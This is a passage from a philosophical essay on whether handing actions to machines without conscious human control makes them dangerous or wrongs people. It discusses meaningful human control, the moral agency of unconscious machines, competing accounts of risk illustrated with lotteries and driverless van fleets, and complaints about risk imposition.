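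A system can meet both conditions without anyone watching it. A driverless shuttle between two airport terminals could do so if it ran on a fenced lane. Largely because of the fence, it would need to respond to only a few reasons, such as stopping when something blocks the lane and staying put when the airport closes the line. It would have to do this reliably in all weather, and the engineer in charge would have to know what its sensors can miss and accept that people will hold her responsible if anyone gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles, because a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it never meets any.

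Loi and Spielkamp describe an employee who uses software to rate job applicants from their CVs. Because of poor training, she doesn't know that it is unsuitable for some posts, and her managers encourage her to use it for all of them and give her little time to check. Suppose she can see and overrule every rating, but the ratings for those posts depend on features of a CV that have nothing to do with the job. The software then fails the tracking condition, since nobody has good reason to choose staff that way. It would still pass the tracing condition if somebody else understood it and accepted responsibility. But perhaps the programmers know where the ratings go wrong but think hiring is the customer's responsibility, while the managers accept that responsibility but overestimate the software. In that case nobody has all the understanding that the tracing condition requires, so the software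 fails that condition too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

The shuttle is much better controlled than the hiring, even though the engineer supervises none of the shuttle's decisions and the employee supervises every hiring decision. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly reject the idea behind it. They say that control in the morally relevant sense does not require directing an action from close by or at the time. They don't think control from a distance is easy, though. A general who sends out an autonomous weapon would have to know, among other things, how well it can obey the laws of war in that place, how quickly her staff could deactivate it and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They doubt that following today's official procedures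 would be enough.

Meaningful human control does not make a system safe or good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both conditions are met when a commander, to gain an advantage, uses a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war, because the weapon responds to her bad reasons and she is clearly to blame. This is plausible as a claim about blame, but it shows that the tracking condition is ambiguous. The "relevant moral reasons" seem to be the reasons a person actually acts on in the commander's case, but the reasons that ought to govern the car in the case of a car that follows traffic law.

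A machine can also be under somebody's control without being under the control of the person who delegated to it. A self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit when its passenger wants it to tracks the legislators' reasons rather than the passenger's. It can therefore be under meaningful human control even though the passenger has little control over its speed. A defender of premise 2 could use this point, since the premise concerns the person who delegates. But the point applies equally to a taxi driver who refuses to speed, and we would not say that the passenger has therefore lost control of the destination.

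When nobody meets the tracing condition, there may be a responsibility gap, in which blame seems fitting but there is no one to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are other gaps besides blame. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, or a public agency its decisions to citizens. Engineers may also fail to see that preventing harm is part of their job. This last gap matters most for control because it exists before anything has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce gaps in blame without any learning machines, when so many people contribute to a decision that none of them could have foreseen or prevented the outcome. If so, a firm that replaces a badly organised department with a well-understood machine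 might gain meaningful control.

### Outsourcing and integration

A machine can also take part in a person's action by becoming part of her. In a talk on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes outsourcing, in which a person gets a machine to do something for her, from integration, in which the machine is joined to her body. People can outsource an action itself, as a manufacturer does with a factory robot, or only the advice about what to do, as a driver does with satellite navigation. An integrated machine can enhance a person's conscious thinking or bypass it.

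Danaher retells the case of a patient, Mr B, whose doctors treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in his brain. The treatment generally worked, but one day, while the device was on, he developed a strong urge to listen to Johnny Cash and bought all the singer's CDs and DVDs. When the device was off, the urge went away.

Mr B presumably had direct conscious control over every purchase, since he knew what he was buying and could feel himself handing over the money. But Danaher suspects that the desire behind the purchases bypassed his ability to reflect on it and decide whether to endorse it. The van's dispatcher, by contrast, has no direct control over the driving, but she wants the parcel delivered for reasons of her own and has had every chance to think about them. If Danaher is right about Mr B, integration can weaken a person's control over what she wants while leaving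 her direct conscious control intact, and premise 2 would direct attention to the wrong case. Hardly anyone chooses their taste in music, so Mr B may be less unusual than he seems, although his taste did come and go with a switch.

Mr B's responsibility for what he does with the device on depends a good deal on who controls the switch. He may seem responsible if he knows what the device does to him and can turn it off, though Danaher is wary of this conclusion because a patient who needs the device to keep a crippling illness away has little choice. If another person or a computer program controls the switch, Danaher thinks the patient is no longer responsible, even if the device improves his thinking. This seems right, and it fits Nyholm's list, in which the power to stop something is a dimension of control that another person can hold.

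Outsourcing only the advice can be dangerous too. In March 2015 a man in the Chicago area was concentrating on his satellite navigation, missed the signs saying a bridge was closed, and drove off it. He survived, but his wife died. He was driving the car himself, so he had about as much direct control as premise 2 could require, but he had no check on whether the advice still fitted the road in front of him.

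The line between outsourcing and integration isn't sharp. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which a commander decides and acts, and Nyholm thinks people may act through some AI systems as extensions of their own agency. On these views, a machine could be part of someone's agency without being implanted. Whether the person can notice and reject what the machine contributes may matter more than where the machine is. By that standard, an email program that waits for approval may be more under its user's control than an implant that alters its user's moods.

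### When the machine itself is not conscious

The phrase "without conscious control" can also describe the machine. On this reading, the trouble with handing an action to a machine is that the machine isn't aware of what it is doing. This would be the missing difference between the machine and the chauffeur. The argument assumes only that the machines people now use aren't conscious, not that machines could never be.

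Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they have no feelings. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform. Her argument is roughly that acting for a moral reason requires valuing something, and that valuing something requires being able to feel. A robot that sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping may offer to carry it, but on Véliz's view it is only following an instruction. The woman's struggle isn't a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms are like.

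Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because people can only program it. That is less obvious now than in 2021, since people routinely change what a chatbot does by explaining in ordinary language why they want something else. She could answer that the chatbot still doesn't care about the explanation. But her argument would then depend entirely on whether the machine cares, and how it responds to reasons would no longer be evidence either way.

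Véliz's conclusion also concerns responsibility much more than danger. She worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and managers who are to blame will escape it. This is a good reason not to blame a self-driving van, but it doesn't make the van more likely to hit anyone. As she notes, hurricanes do harm without being agents.

Part of her argument does bear on danger. She doubts that anyone can reduce morality to a set of rules, so a machine will at best follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But vaccinating children is right even though it makes them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but sooner or later the robot will meet a case nobody thought of.

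This is a serious worry, and it applies to machines that learn from examples as well as to those that follow hand-written rules. The wolf classifier learned to use snow as a proxy for wolves, and nobody noticed while the photographs were of the usual kind. But it isn't clear that the worry has anything to do with consciousness, since a conscious classifier that responded to snow would have been just as bad. People use proxies too, as when an interviewer treats a firm handshake as a sign of honesty.

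Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that robots can't replicate human moral judgement, because no list of rules captures it. The second is that even if a robot made all the right decisions, it couldn't make them for the right reasons. Suppose two soldiers fire only at lawful targets, one because he believes his cause is just and the other because he enjoys killing and doesn't want to go to prison. Many people would think it wrong to send the second soldier to the front, even if his record were perfect. A robot doesn't enjoy killing, but like the second soldier, it doesn't act for the right reasons.

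Part of the unease about the second soldier is surely fear of what he would do if he could get away with it. His motive is evidence of how he would behave in other circumstances, which makes him dangerous in the ordinary sense. If it were certain that he would never fire at anyone else, he would be no more dangerous to civilians than his comrade. Sending him or the robot may still be wrong, but it would have to be a moral wrong that doesn't change the chances of harm.

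Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, goes further and argues that a machine without experiences could act for moral reasons in the full sense. On her account, an agent responding to moral reasons has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and adjust what it does accordingly. Suppose the quick way home would injure a bystander and the long way would injure no one. An agent that registers the injury, counts it against the quick route and takes the long one has responded to a moral reason, and this description includes no feelings. Feelings often help people with each step, but Semler thinks there are other ways to get the same information. For example, people can know that hurting an octopus is wrong without being able to imagine what its pain is like.

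The octopus example doesn't quite settle the question, because everyone who thinks about octopuses has felt some pain. Véliz holds that a person needn't have experienced every kind of pain, only have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler replies that her opponents still have to explain why a little experience of pain would be enough when knowing that pain is bad is not. She admits that her view is partly speculative, because nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

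By an unconscious agent, Semler means one that has no subjective experience. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available for use in others, such as memory and reasoning. This is close to the awareness that Levy thought responsibility requires. So an argument against unconscious machines based on Levy's view would apply only to machines whose parts don't share information, whether or not those machines feel anything.

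### Sociopaths and machines

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has claimed that AI without consciousness would resemble a sociopath, which is the most alarming version of the worry about danger. Véliz uses a similar comparison to argue that intelligence alone doesn't make someone a moral agent. Her evidence is that psychopaths can be as intelligent as anyone and can discuss moral arguments, but seem to feel no remorse or sympathy.

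A weakness of the comparison is that psychopaths are conscious. They lack certain emotions but have plenty of other experiences. They are at most evidence that consciousness without sympathy is dangerous, and we can't infer from them what something with no experiences at all would do.

Semler suggests other explanations of how psychopaths behave. They may understand morality well enough but be bad at acting on it, or unwilling to, or their trouble may come from wider failures of self-control and reasoning. She also reports that other philosophers have compared psychopaths with autistic people. According to that work, psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, while autistic people show the reverse pattern. Some conclude that sharing feelings is what makes a moral agent, but the comparison doesn't establish this if psychopaths' other deficits could explain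 their conduct.

A sociopath is dangerous because he wants money, power or excitement and sympathy doesn't hold him back. A thermostat has no sympathy either, but it has no goal that hurting people would help it reach. A more capable machine might have one. Véliz cites Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which implies that a very intelligent machine might be indifferent to everyone's welfare. That is a reason to fear some unconscious machines, but the danger comes from their goals and how they respond when people's interests get in the way, so a machine that felt pleasure when it reached a harmful goal would be no safer.

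A machine's lack of feelings can even be an advantage. Semler mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers, because fear and frustration wouldn't distort their decisions. That depends on how well the weapons can tell civilians from combatants, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the weapons of 2018 could not do this reliably.

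All this supports the view that a machine's danger depends on how it responds to reasons, and on nothing else about its inner life. Two machines that would behave identically in every possible situation would cause the same harms with the same probabilities, even if only one of them were conscious. Consciousness can therefore affect how dangerous a machine is only by affecting what it does or would do.

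Véliz and Graziano could accept this and still say that, in practice, nothing behaves well enough without feelings. Researchers could test that claim by putting machines in unfamiliar situations where the usual proxies don't match the real reasons, as when a child cries at a vaccination. If machines did as well there as careful people, feelings would not be necessary for behaving safely in that kind of work. If, however good their training, they kept failing in just those places where a person would have felt that something was wrong, the claim would look much stronger. It would still be hard to show that the lack of feelings caused the failures. Researchers would need to compare two machines that differed only in whether they were conscious, and nobody knows how to build such a pair or tell which was which.

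No experiment of this kind would settle the dispute over acting for the right reasons, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection already supposes that the machine gets every decision right. Anyone who finds the objection convincing has to explain what is still wrong with those decisions and whom they wrong, and more evidence about behaviour won't help explain that.

The chauffeur's consciousness may matter as evidence of how he will drive. A passenger who gets into a stranger's taxi knows very little about the driver's record, but he knows that the driver can be hurt and almost certainly doesn't want to crash. He can also guess fairly well what will frighten another person or make him slow down. He has no such grounds for trusting an unfamiliar machine, so he has to rely much more on its past behavior and on whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions.

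## Whether lacking control is the same as being at risk

A taxi passenger may have very good reasons to trust his driver, but he still can't stop the car from hitting a wall. According to premise 3, this lack of control is itself a risk. On the conceptual reading, being at risk means lacking control. Three of the four main philosophical accounts of risk do not mention control.

### The deadly lottery

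On the probabilistic account, a bad event is riskier the more probable it is. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, take this to be the orthodox view, and they measure the probability against a body of evidence. If $E$ is the evidence, event $A$ is riskier than event $B$ exactly when

$$\Pr(A \mid E) > \Pr(B \mid E)$$

This measure leaves out how bad the event would be, unlike the common one that multiplies probability by severity. Ebert and colleagues doubt that severity affects how people ordinarily compare the risks of events. A plane crash would be far worse than a flight next to an irritating person, but saying that the risk of a crash is greater would be misleading. Most of the comparisons below are between equally bad harms, so severity makes no difference to them.

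Duncan Pritchard, the best-known critic of the probabilistic account, imagines a lottery that everyone must enter and whose winner dies a gruesome death. Each person's chance of dying is tiny, say one in fourteen million. But Pritchard thinks everyone is at high risk, because any given ticket would win if a few coloured balls fell slightly differently.

His alternative is the modal account. Philosophers call a complete way that things could have gone a "possible world", and they call a world close if little about the actual world would have to change to produce it. On the modal account, the risk of an event depends on how close the nearest world is in which it happens. If $d(w)$ is the distance of world $w$ from the actual world, $A$ is riskier than $B$ exactly when

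$$\min_{w \in A} d(w) < \min_{w \in B} d(w)$$

where $w \in A$ means that $A$ happens in $w$. A world in which a particular ticket wins is very close, so the modal account makes the risk of death high. The probabilistic account makes it very low, not far from the risk of dying by lightning in a given year, which O’Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, put at about one in 19 million.

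Pritchard isn't obviously right about the lottery. It is a horrifying institution, but that may be because somebody runs it on purpose and because it is certain to kill someone if people hold all the tickets. Neither fact makes any particular player likely to die.

Pritchard also describes two cases in which he stipulates that the odds against a hidden bomb exploding are fourteen million to one. In the first, the bomb will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. In the second, it will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish in her next speech. He judges that the lottery bomb is clearly riskier.

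When Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people, more preferred the far-fetched bomb than the lottery bomb, but most said the risk was equal. The preference may have other causes. Six lottery numbers are easy to imagine, while the Queen's Polish needs a story to explain it. People may also not believe the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a ten-goal upset of this kind, and if the other two conditions were about as unlikely and all three were independent, the odds of an explosion would be about one in 125 billion. The far-fetched bomb would then be less risky even on the probabilistic account. So the two cases provide some evidence about what people would rather face, but not much about what risk is.

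### An objection about asbestos

The main objection to the modal account is that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so any harm that happens was at the highest possible risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone who is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders whether it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal risk of asbestos is as high as it can be, however good the evidence against it. O'Sullivan and Mace add a neighbour who has the same evidence about his own wall, which contains none. The two men ought to take the same precautions, but on the modal account one faces a greater risk than the other.

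Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, raise a similar problem about dice. Suppose a gambler throws a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die, and will lose a large sum for each die that lands on 1. Both do. On the modal account, the two throws are equally risky, even though the six-sided die was twice as likely to land on 1.

Pritchard replies that the objection rests on confusing the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. He thinks risk is an objective feature of the world, and people with limited evidence can reasonably misjudge such features. If the driller has good evidence that the wall is safe, he can reasonably judge the risk to be low, even if he is wrong.

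This reply explains how the driller can make a reasonable mistake, but it doesn't make the modal account useful to him. O'Sullivan and Mace side with Martin Smith, who points out that on the modal account a low risk of asbestos implies that there is no asbestos. So the driller can't reasonably judge the risk to be low unless he can also reasonably judge that the wall contains no asbestos, and then he would have little need to ask about the risk. People normally talk about risk when they can't rule out a harm. A van's dispatcher, for example, can call the next trip low-risk without claiming to know that nobody will get hurt.

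In *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, Yang (2021) doubts that anyone has given a reason to care about modal risk. He also argues that people can't judge how often something happens across close possible worlds without first judging how probable it is.

Even if Pritchard were right, his modal account would give premise 3 little support. The account separates risk from probability, and it explains one way the power to step in might matter. If a supervisor can halt a machine, harm requires both a fault in the machine and a lapse by the supervisor, which may put the nearest harmful world further away. But a second automatic brake could have the same effect without giving anyone more control.

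### What would need explaining

Ebert and colleagues propose a third account, the normic account, on which an event is riskier the more normal the most normal world in which it happens, considering only worlds that fit the evidence. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would call for a special explanation, not merely if it is infrequent. If a car fails to start, there must be some reason, such as a flat battery, but no lottery result needs more explanation than any other. The normic account therefore agrees with the modal account that the lottery bomb is riskier.

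The normic account avoids the asbestos objection, because abnormal things do happen. O'Sullivan and Mace give the example of a woman who left the office on time to catch a train on a reliable line. Given this evidence, the risk that she missed the train is low, even if she did miss it.

But the normic account has trouble distinguishing degrees of risk. Ebert and colleagues describe two bombs, each set to explode if a particular lottery combination wins. The odds are one in fourteen million for the first and one in a billion for the second. Neither winning combination would need explaining, so the bombs carry the same normic risk, although anyone forced to live near one should choose the one with the longer odds. Ebert and colleagues accept both a probabilistic and a normic notion of risk. O'Sullivan and Mace also think people need more than one notion, because people have to reduce harm in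 different kinds of uncertain situation.

Hirvelä and Paterson prefer a single measure that combines how many worlds contain the harm with how close those worlds are. If $s(w)$ is the similarity of world $w$ to the actual world, the risk of $A$ is

$$R(A) = \frac{\sum_{w \in A} s(w)}{\sum_{w} s(w)}$$

Suppose five possible worlds have similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. A harm that happens only in the worlds scored 0.5 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.6/3, or 0.2. Measuring risk this way avoids the result that everything that happens was maximally risky.

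None of these definitions includes control. If one of them is right, a machine that nobody controls is risky only if harm is probable enough, close enough or normal enough, so Premise 3 requires a different kind of account of risk.

### Prchal's aircraft

Broncano-Berrocal separates event risk, the risk that something will happen, from agent-relative risk, the risk that a particular person is at. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck*, he accepts both the probabilistic and the modal accounts of event risk, and thinks scientists normally use the probabilistic one while the modal one fits everyday thinking better. His definition of risk as lack of control over a damaging event applies only to the agent-relative kind. The definition requires damage because a leaf about to fall a thousand kilometres away is also beyond a person's control but poses no risk to her.

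Broncano-Berrocal's main example is the pilot Eduard Prchal, who took off from Gibraltar on 4 July 1943 with the Polish prime minister, Władysław Sikorski, on board. Sixteen seconds later the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing Sikorski, but Prchal survived. Investigators never established the cause, but the usual explanation is that the elevator controls, which raise and lower the aircraft's nose, had jammed, so Prchal couldn't pull up. Broncano-Berrocal says that Prchal was at high risk of death because he had lost control of the steering. On a normal take-off, a pilot has control over whether he survives.

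The jammed elevator took away Prchal's control and also made a fatal crash much more probable, so his case doesn't show which of the two made the flight risky for him. Sikorski was a passenger and couldn't have flown the aircraft even if everything had worked. The jam therefore took no direct control away from him, but it still put him in far more danger. If his risk had been his own lack of direct control, it would have been the same on every flight he took.

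Broncano-Berrocal has a wider notion of control that may help with this. A person has effective control over something when she competently brings it to the state she wants, usually by acting on it. She has tracking control when she actively checks its state, so that she could take effective control if necessary, or at least act on what she learns. The watchful pilot on autopilot has tracking control, and so does a pilot who sees that her aircraft is beyond saving and jumps with a parachute. Farmers can't affect the sun, but Broncano-Berrocal thinks they can competently count on enough sunlight to grow their crops. The kind of control a person needs to be safe depends on the situation, and sometimes she needs both.

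Broncano-Berrocal also has two arguments that probability can't explain the risks people are at. The first compares a lottery with one winner to a lottery with one loser, where both have the same number of tickets and losing is equally bad. Losing is much less probable in the second lottery, but someone who loses it has at least as much bad luck as someone who loses the first. He explains this by saying that nobody controls either draw, so the players of both lotteries are at the same risk of losing.

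That may be right about luck, but it is hard to believe about risk. Suppose that the losers die, as in Broncano-Berrocal's version of the deadly lottery. If there are a million players with one ticket each, 999,999 die in a lottery with one winner, and one dies in a lottery with one loser. Players in both lotteries have the same lack of control and stand to lose their lives, so his account implies that they are at equal risk. But anyone forced to choose would want a ticket for the lottery with one loser, and would be right to call it less risky.

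A defender could answer that the player should choose between the lotteries based on event risk, which does differ. But then agent-relative risk doesn't help her choose, and it is unclear why she should care about it.

In the second argument, a company's workers fear that a hostile takeover will cost them their jobs. The company's legal defence has failed, but the workers don't know that a rival has long planned to ruin the buyer that same day. Broncano-Berrocal argues that losing their jobs was never probable, yet they were at risk until the rival acted, since otherwise their panic would be hard to explain. The argument works only if the relevant probability takes the rival's secret plan into account. On the workers' evidence, losing their jobs was quite probable, so a probabilistic account of the kind Ebert and colleagues describe can explain their panic.

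Similarly, people who don't know that a driverless van is safe may reasonably fear it, but better evidence could remove that fear without giving them any more control.

### A train, the sunrise and a demolition

A woman is reading on a train with good brakes, sound track and careful staff. She can't drive or stop the train, and she isn't watching the signals. A man is reading on another train, which has worn brakes. They have equally little control over whether their trains crash, and a crash would be equally bad for both, but he is clearly at greater risk.

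Broncano-Berrocal could say that the woman has tracking control if she knows the line's record and can count on the train as farmers count on the sun. But suppose the passenger beside her knows nothing about the railway. It would be strange if he were at greater risk of dying in the same crash. Her knowledge may help her choose a safe train, but it doesn't make her safer once she is aboard.

This leads to a dilemma for premise 3. If having good reason to rely on a process is enough for tracking control over it, then someone who delegates to a machine with a proven record may have tracking control over it, in which case the premise won't apply to her. If it isn't enough, everyone who reads on a well-kept train is at risk in the same sense as everyone who reads on a neglected one. The premise would then apply to reliable machines, but we would learn very little about them from it.

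Jennifer Lackey raised a similar difficulty in *What luck is not* (2008), where she argued that lack of control is neither necessary nor sufficient for luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her counterexample to sufficiency is the sunrise. Nobody controls it, and it matters to everyone, but it doesn't happen by luck.

Wayne Riggs answers that people can exploit events they don't control. He imagines two captives facing execution. One knows that an eclipse is due at that hour and that their captors will take it as a divine order to stop. She can plan around the eclipse, so Riggs thinks only the other captive is lucky to go free. Broncano-Berrocal similarly replies that people keep track of sunrises and make use of them, so sunrises are under their tracking control.

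E. J. Coffman then described a woman who lives underground, has forgotten about sunrises and doesn't know that her home runs on solar power. She neither tracks the sun nor exploits it, but Coffman denies that she is lucky when it rises each morning. Defenders of the lack-of-control account can say that she is lucky, just as people call someone lucky to live in a region without earthquakes even if he has never thought about it.

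This reply is fair for luck but works badly for risk. We may call the man lucky to live where there are no earthquakes, but we wouldn't say that he is at risk of one. Likewise, the woman underground has no control over whether the sun rises, and it would be disastrous for her if it didn't. She is still at no real risk of that, and the obvious reason is that the sun is certain to rise, or as near to certain as anything can be.

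Lackey gives a counterexample to the claim that an event must be outside someone's control to be a matter of luck for them. A demolition worker designs a system to blow up a warehouse and presses the button, unaware that a mouse has chewed through the connecting wires. The current comes back by pure accident, and the warehouse explodes as planned. Lackey says that the explosion was both under the worker's control and a matter of luck.

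Coffman and Neil Levy reply that an action needn't be lucky just because its circumstances are. Suppose a lifeguard gets to work early by accident, sees a swimmer in trouble and saves him by skill. The rescue wasn't lucky, even though she was there by luck. This reply fits the lifeguard better than the demolition worker, whose skill would have achieved nothing if the current had stayed off.

Broncano-Berrocal's answer is better. He says the worker had effective control, because pressing the button set off the explosion, but not tracking control, because she hadn't checked the wires. On his account, though, an event can be "beyond control" because a person lacks either kind of control, depending on the situation, so a defender may be able to pick whichever kind gives the right verdict. The account needs a rule for choosing between them that doesn't depend on already knowing who is at risk.

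### Whose risk?

Broncano-Berrocal's account explains a person's risk by her own lack of control and her own interests, so even if it were correct, it wouldn't show that a dispatcher's lack of control over a driverless van puts a pedestrian at risk. A dispatcher who can't recall the van may herself be at risk of losing it, facing a lawsuit or living with the knowledge that it killed someone. The pedestrian's risk depends on what the pedestrian controls. If he can see the van coming and step back, he has some tracking control whether or not the dispatcher has a switch.

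People who worry about delegation mostly worry about putting others at risk, which is called risk imposition. Premise 3 must refer to this kind of risk if the conclusion is that delegating an action is a risk to the public. Risk imposition is different from being at risk oneself. A mountaineer climbing alone may be at great risk without endangering anyone else, while someone who throws bricks off a high bridge from behind a railing may be quite safe.

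Lack of control doesn't determine whether someone imposes a risk either. A skilled assassin has excellent control over his rifle, which puts his target in more danger. A passenger who falls asleep on a train has no control over it, but it would be odd to say that this endangers workers on the line, since they are in the same danger whether she is asleep or awake.

A defender could connect the two senses with a principle, for example that a person puts others at risk whenever she starts something that could hurt them and that they can't control. This is plausible, but it applies equally to driving a van oneself. To distinguish delegation, the principle would have to be that the agent's own lack of control puts others at risk, and Broncano-Berrocal's account gives no reason to believe that. Whether people have a moral complaint about being exposed in this way is a separate question.

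### Four verdicts on the vans

The four accounts also give different reasons for their verdicts on the two vans with equal accident rates, one with an attentive driver and the other driverless and out of reach.

On the probabilistic account, the vans are equally risky by stipulation.

On the modal account, how risky each van is depends on what would have to change for it to hit someone. Perhaps a child runs out just as the driver glances at a mirror, or perhaps a child runs out where the driverless van's sensors have a blind spot. These possible worlds seem about equally close to the actual one, so the vans would be about equally risky. If the driverless van could hit someone only after several independent safeguards had failed, it might be less risky than the other, even with nobody able to stop it. If either van were actually going to injure someone on its next trip, that van would be at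 maximal risk of doing so.

On the normic account, the vans are equally risky if an injury caused by either would call for the same sort of explanation. We would want to know why an attentive driver or a well-tested machine hit someone. One van would have a higher normic risk if its accidents needed no explanation beyond chance, as with a program that made random choices and occasionally made a harmful one. But people's attention also lapses for no particular reason, so the driver's van could be the one with the higher normic risk.

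On the lack-of-control account, the vans do pose different risks to some people. The driver controls her van, so if the dispatcher can phone her, he has more control over that trip than over the driverless one. He is therefore at greater risk, in Broncano-Berrocal's sense, from the driverless van. The pedestrian controls neither van and has the same chance to get out of the way of each, so he is at equal risk from both.

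The pedestrian is not at greater risk on any of the accounts just because the van has no conscious driver. On the lack-of-control account, which is the most favourable to premise 3, the person who delegated bears the extra risk.

### Two fleets

In another comparison, the risks seem to differ even though the averages are equal. Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless vans, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing one person, regardless of what the other vans do. A second company also runs 10,000 driverless vans, but they share a fault. Each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the fault will make every van kill one person, and otherwise nobody dies.

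Both companies can expect one death a year on average:

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = 1$$

But the chance of at least one death is very different. For the independent fleet it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63 per cent. For the fleet with the shared fault it is 0.01 per cent, and in that case 10,000 people would die. In the independent fleet, even ten deaths in a year would be extraordinary, with a chance of roughly one in nine million. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically spread around the average, is about 1 death for the independent fleet and about 100 for the other.

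People can reasonably care about this difference. A hospital could cope with one or two casualties a year but not with 10,000 at once, so a city might prefer the independent fleet. Someone who mainly wanted a year without any deaths would prefer the shared fault, because it gives a 99.99 per cent chance of no deaths. If every van endangers a different person, each person's chance of dying is one in 10,000 either way.

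The example of the fleets shows that expected harm can leave out something important, the spread of possible outcomes. That spread consists entirely of how many people might die and with what probability. If two fleets had the same probability for every number of deaths, they would have the same spread, regardless of what anyone controlled. So while a defender of premise 3 might use the example to argue that there is more to risk than expected harm, it doesn't support the contentious idea that risk is independent of the probabilities of outcomes.

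The fleets are also a problem for the modal and normic accounts. Both imply that the risk of "$A$ or $B$" is never higher than the larger of the two separate risks, since the nearest or most normal world in which either happens is the nearest or most normal world for one of them. This permits what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning, in which someone concludes that being late for work is low-risk because each way of being late is low-risk. They point out that regulators reason in much this way when they ignore any hazard below a set threshold. Hirvelä and Paterson object that small risks can add up. A regulator who assessed the independent fleet one van at a time might approve all 10,000 vans and miss a 63 per cent chance that somebody would die.

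Machines can share a fault in a way that people rarely do. Ten thousand drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week, while 10,000 vans running the same software might. But the drivers could all have vans with the same defective brakes, and a company could run several different programs in its driverless fleet. How far a fault spreads depends on what the vehicles have in common, and removing conscious control doesn't by itself change that.

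## Whether an uncontrolled machine wrongs people it never hurts

When Google was testing self-driving cars on the streets of Chandler, Arizona, in 2018, residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, quote two of the complaints. After one of the cars nearly hit his ten-year-old son, Mr O'Polka said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

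Mr O'Polka complained about danger, so a good enough safety record might have satisfied him. His wife's complaint could still be valid even if the cars were safer than any human driver. On the moral reading, premise 3 depends on a complaint like hers, one that people have against an uncontrolled machine even if it never hurts them.

### Whether a risk can be a harm

Suppose a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, she never does it again and the housemate never finds out. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen, 2022) discusses a case like this as an example of pure risk, meaning risk that never turns into injury. Almost everyone agrees that the woman did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether she also harmed her housemate.

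Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, argued that a risk can be a harm in itself because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one leaves them worse off whatever happens next. Bowen objects that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. Someone who wants an apple from a high branch also wants a ladder, but satisfying that extra desire doesn't make her life go better than that of someone who could reach the apple from the ground. Likewise, the housemate wanted not to be at risk because she wanted not to be shot, and nobody shot her. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but calls it widely unpopular.

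In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) appeals to autonomy instead. He builds on Joseph Raz's view that people lead autonomous lives only if they have enough acceptable options. If someone hides a trap on a path, walking there stops being an acceptable option, even for people who never go that way and never hear about the trap. Oberdiek thinks other risks narrow people's options too. If a bullet passes just to the left of a man's head, a step to the left would have killed him, so he had fewer safe options at that moment than he thought.

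The view that risk wrongs people by taking away their options works better for traps than for guns. Placani (2017) points out in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that someone could shoot at a person in a coma and miss. The victim could not have moved anyway, but the shot was still a serious wrong. Even a victim who was awake would probably complain that somebody had tried to kill him, rather than that he had lost the option of moving left.

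Placani therefore thinks that some risks harm people by setting back their interest in dignity. In her main cases, somebody imposes a risk in order to injure a person who hasn't consented. For example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, but a car gets in the way and she gives up. Placani holds that the mother is already worse off, because her daughter has made her a target and so denied her equal moral worth. Bowen replies that risking someone's life is disrespectful because people have a duty not to do it, so disrespect can't explain the duty.

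### Deadly bingo

Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that all three accounts fail because a risk can't interfere with anyone's interests. He considers two possible meanings of "risk".

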